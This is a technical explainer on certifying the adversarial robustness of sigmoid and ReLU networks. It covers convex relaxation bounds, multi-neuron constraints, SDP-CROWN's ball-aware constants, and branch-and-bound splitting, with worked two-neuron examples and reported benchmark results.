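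The envelope is straight between z = −2 and z = 0.917, where the sigmoid is 0.119 and 0.714. The height 0.527 is an average of these two values, with weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. In effect, the relaxation lets x₃ average its outputs over two inputs, one with a sum of −2 and the other with a sum of 0.917. The real network can't do this at the worst input, where the other neuron, x₄ = σ(x₁ − x₂), has a sum of −2. The only input in the box that produces that sum is (−1, 1), which makes x₁ + x₂ exactly 0.

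The box allows only pairs of weighted sums (z₃, z₄) with |z₃| + |z₄| ≤ 2, which form a diamond. Back-substitution uses this constraint when it minimises the final linear function, but the lines are drawn without it. Each neuron's envelope depends only on that neuron's interval, as if any value of z₃ could occur with any value of z₄.

### How large the gap is in trained networks

Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier" and measured it in 2019. Their theory covers sigmoid and tanh, but their experiments used only ReLU networks. They computed the envelope relaxation with the tightest intervals it can give. No choice of single lines can beat this relaxation. The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "True error" is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an attacker can get it to misclassify.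 The range for true error comes from an exact solver with a one-hour time limit. The last two columns give the share of images for which each relaxation fails to prove robustness.

| Training | Perturbation | True error | Best relaxation | Fast fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On a relaxed bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

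In the first row, at least 12.9 percent of the images are robust but can't be verified with any choice of single lines. Replacing the fast rule with the best relaxation recovers 8.7 points, so the barrier accounts for more of the shortfall than the choice of lines does. The gap is small in the third row because training on a relaxed bound produces networks on which the relaxation works well.

Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbation an attack could find, on ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. This ratio overstates the barrier if the attack missed smaller perturbations, so the table is better evidence.

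### Constraints on several neurons at once

One way past the barrier is to bound combinations of activations directly. In the two-neuron network, the best single lines imply

x₄ − x₃ ≥ 0.105z₄ − 0.204z₃ − 0.198.

This constant allows both lines to be exact at the same time, at z₄ = −2 and z₃ = 0.917, say, but that pair lies outside the diamond. If we search only the diamond, the constant improves to −0.181. Writing the margin as 6x₄ + (x₄ − x₃), we can use the single line for the first term and the joint constraint for the second:

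margin ≥ 0.735z₄ − 0.204z₃ + 1.794 ≥ 0.324.

One joint constraint thus closes more than half of the gap. The constraint 7x₄ − x₃ ≥ 0.334 would close all of it, but finding the constant 0.334 is the original verification problem. Joint constraints are useful when the groups are small enough that the search takes little computation.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, build such constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. Their method first runs DeepPoly, then scores each neuron by how much its relaxation seems to loosen the output bounds and picks the highest-scoring neurons from one layer. It sums the chosen activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1 and corrects each sum with linear terms, as in the example. The groups stay small because the number of new combinations grows quickly, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three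 and 72 for four. A gradient search tightens the constant in each constraint, and a linear programming solver then uses the new constraints to narrow the intervals.

They added this to Marabou, a verifier that also splits problems into cases, and tested it on 344 robustness queries. The enhanced version solved 301, and ordinary Marabou solved 202. Only one of the six networks had sigmoid layers, which made up three of its ten hidden layers. On that network, the enhanced version solved 27 of 36 queries and ordinary Marabou solved 18. All 36 queries concern a single test image, so the result is weak evidence that the method helps on sigmoid networks.

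Broader evidence comes from PRIMA, an earlier verifier that constrains small groups of neurons. In results that Shi and colleagues collected for four sigmoid networks, PRIMA certified 233 of 400 images, compared with 141 for DeepPoly's fixed lines, so joint constraints clearly help. But good single lines helped more in these tests. Optimised single lines certified 289 of the same images and also beat PRIMA on all four tanh networks.

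Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider joint constraints on all the neurons of a layer that are as precise as any convex relaxation allows. These would be exact with one hidden layer but can be inexact with more, because the later layers receive the convex hull of the earlier outputs, which includes all weighted averages of those outputs as well as the outputs themselves.

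In the ReLU example, the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their average, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. Its true minimum is 1, but the relaxation includes (1, 1), so it can't certify a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together removes the problem only if the relaxation covers the whole network at once. The result extends to sigmoid and tanh, and the proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

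### Bounds that fit a ball

The shape of the input region also creates relations between neurons. In an ℓ₂ ball, for example, the coordinates can't all reach their extremes at once. Line-based verifiers usually draw their lines over the box around the ball and use the ball only in the final minimisation. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

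Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate the loss with −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1. On [−1, 1], the best upper line for each ReLU is x/2 + 1/2. Adding the two gives

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) ≥ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1.

On the box, this is the tightest bound with these slopes. On the disc, the constant −1 can be replaced by −0.707, an improvement by a factor of √2. No pair of separately valid lines with the same slopes could give this bound. If the new constant were split equally, each upper line would be x/2 + 0.354, which is 0.854 at x = 1, below the ReLU's value of 1. The sum of the two lines is valid only because x₁ and x₂ can't both be 1 on the disc.

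SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes from ordinary propagation and improves the constant. Its formula for the constant comes from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that can represent relations between neurons but is normally too slow for large networks. The formula adds only one adjustable parameter per layer. Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant improves by a factor of at most √n for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For other cases they rely on experiments.

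On the largest CIFAR-10 network tested, with about 65,000 neurons, α-CROWN certified 2.5 percent of 200 images and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5 percent. An attack showed that no method could certify more than 72.5 percent. The networks had been trained to respond only weakly to small input changes, and a crude bound based on that property alone certified 47.5 percent. The comparison shows how badly box-based lines can fit a ball, but certified accuracy might be lower on ordinary networks.

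The proof uses the two straight pieces of the ReLU, but a similar loss affects sigmoid networks. Suppose the weighted sums of 100 sigmoid neurons can be any point in a ball of radius 2 around the origin, so that each sum ranges over [−2, 2]. The steep upper lines add up to 0.204 times the total of the sums, plus 52.7. Each line is exact at z = 0.917, but the point where all 100 sums equal 0.917 is 9.17 from the centre, outside the ball. Within the ball, the same slopes need a constant of only 50.9. With four neurons or fewer, the corresponding point is inside the ball, and the constant cannot be lowered for these slopes.

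### Splitting the interval

A verifier can also divide a neuron's interval and prove the property separately for each part. The lines then need to be valid only on their own part. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], splitting at 0 gives these minimal-area lines:

| Interval | Upper line | Lower line | Area between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0.204z + 0.527 | 0.204z + 0.473 | 0.218 |
| [−2, 0] | 0.190z + 0.500 | 0.197z + 0.466 | 0.081 |
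| [0, 2] | 0.197z + 0.534 | 0.190z + 0.500 | 0.081 |

The total area falls by only a quarter, to 0.163. Halving both parts again reduces it to 0.037, because the gap between chord and curve on a short interval shrinks with the square of the interval's width. Unlike a ReLU, which is exactly linear on each side of a single split at 0, a sigmoid never becomes exactly linear, however many times it is split.

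Splitting x₃ at 0 closes the gap in the two-neuron network. For z₃ ≤ 0, the upper line is the chord, which is exact at 0. For z₃ ≥ 0, the tangent at 0 is also exact there. Both cases certify 0.334, the true minimum. The minimal-area tangent in the second case would give only 0.300, which is worse than the 0.307 without splitting, so the choice of lines still matters. (The verifier can also keep the old line, which remains valid on the smaller interval.)

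A failed proof can suggest where to split. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a strategy of this kind for S-shaped functions, called counterexample-guided refinement. Suppose the verifier had to prove a margin of at least 0.32. The best lines allow a margin of only 0.307 at the input (−1, 1). The network's actual margin there is 0.334, so the counterexample is spurious, and the relaxation needs refining near z₃ = 0.

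GenBaB instead uses its precomputed split points, which minimise the total area between the lines on the two parts. On [−2, 2] with minimal-area lines, the total is smallest at about −1.2 or 1.2, not at 0, and its value there is 0.151. The choice of split point matters if the two-neuron network starts with minimal-area lines, which certify only −0.075. Splitting x₄ at 0 raises the weaker case to −0.021, which is still not enough for a proof, but splitting at −1.2 raises it to 0.257.

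The second proof also needs the condition that defines each case. For z₄ ≥ −1.2, the minimal-area lower line for x₄ is the same as before the split. It is the only line for x₄ used in the lower bound on the margin, so back-substitution over the whole box would again give −0.075. But z₄ + 1.2 ≥ 0 here, so subtracting β(z₄ + 1.2) keeps the lower bound valid for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1.2, the certified bound becomes 0.885. GenBaB handles its splits with multipliers of this kind, which are the β in α,β-CROWN.

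It also has to choose which neuron to split. For each candidate, it draws new lines on the two parts and estimates the resulting output bound. To save time, it uses stored linear bounds on the neuron in terms of the input instead of repeating the full back-substitution.

Shi and colleagues report these totals for sigmoid and tanh networks. The CIFAR-10 images are again only those that CROWN failed to certify with its fixed lines.

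| Networks | Images | Certified with optimised lines | Certified with splitting too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four sigmoid | 400 | 289 | 308 |
| MNIST, four tanh | 400 | 264 | 277 |
| CIFAR-10, four sigmoid | 400 | 126 | 196 |
| CIFAR-10, two tanh | 200 | 31 | 59 |

On the six CIFAR-10 networks, a basic version that split intervals at the midpoint and used an older rule for picking neurons raised the total from 157 to 180. The new rule raised it to 251, and area-based split points added only four more. The large effect of the split point in the two-neuron network is therefore not typical. When the verifier can make many splits, it can correct a poor first split later.

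### Tighter bounds or more splits

A tight first line is most valuable when it makes splitting unnecessary. With the end-exact lines, the verifier can prove the two-neuron network robust without splitting, while with the minimal-area lines it needs two cases. Once splitting starts, the time per bound matters more, because twenty successive binary splits can create about a million cases. A looser bound that takes half the time lets the verifier examine twice as many cases in the same time.

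Current designs reflect this trade-off. After a split, GenBaB updates only the split neuron's interval, which saves time but gives looser bounds. Shmuel and Katz use their joint constraints only before the first split and rely on DeepPoly afterwards. Their version with constraints on nearly all neurons solved only 94 of the 344 queries, fewer than half as many as ordinary Marabou.

They attribute this to the extra running time. That explanation fits most of the networks but not the one with sigmoid layers, where the all-neuron version solved 18 queries in 50 seconds on average, with a limit of 14,100 seconds. The all-neuron version groups neighbouring neurons instead of selecting them by score, so the choice of neurons may have mattered more than the running time.

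Quickly computed bounds can also be too loose for splitting to help much. On the nine-layer sigmoid network for MNIST, GenBaB certified no more images than optimised lines alone, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose. On the largest network tested by Chiu and colleagues, splitting raised certified accuracy only from 2.5 to 5 percent and took 289 seconds per image, while SDP-CROWN reached 63.5 percent in 73 seconds. On the small MNIST network in the same study, however, splitting certified 36 percent and SDP-CROWN 32.5 percent.

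In theory, a tighter relaxation can reduce the number of cases an exact search needs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that, for ReLU networks, a search with the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation never needs more cases in the worst order of splitting than one with single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Their theorem is about the number of cases, not running time, and the joint relaxation takes a lot of computation.

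The clearest evidence on the choice between single lines comes from Xu and colleagues' ReLU experiment, where optimising the lines made the whole search much faster. We don't yet know whether this holds for sigmoid networks. Shi and colleagues varied which neuron to split and where, but did not compare fixed with optimised lines inside the search. Running both with the same splitting rule and time limit would show how much optimisation helps once the verifier can split.
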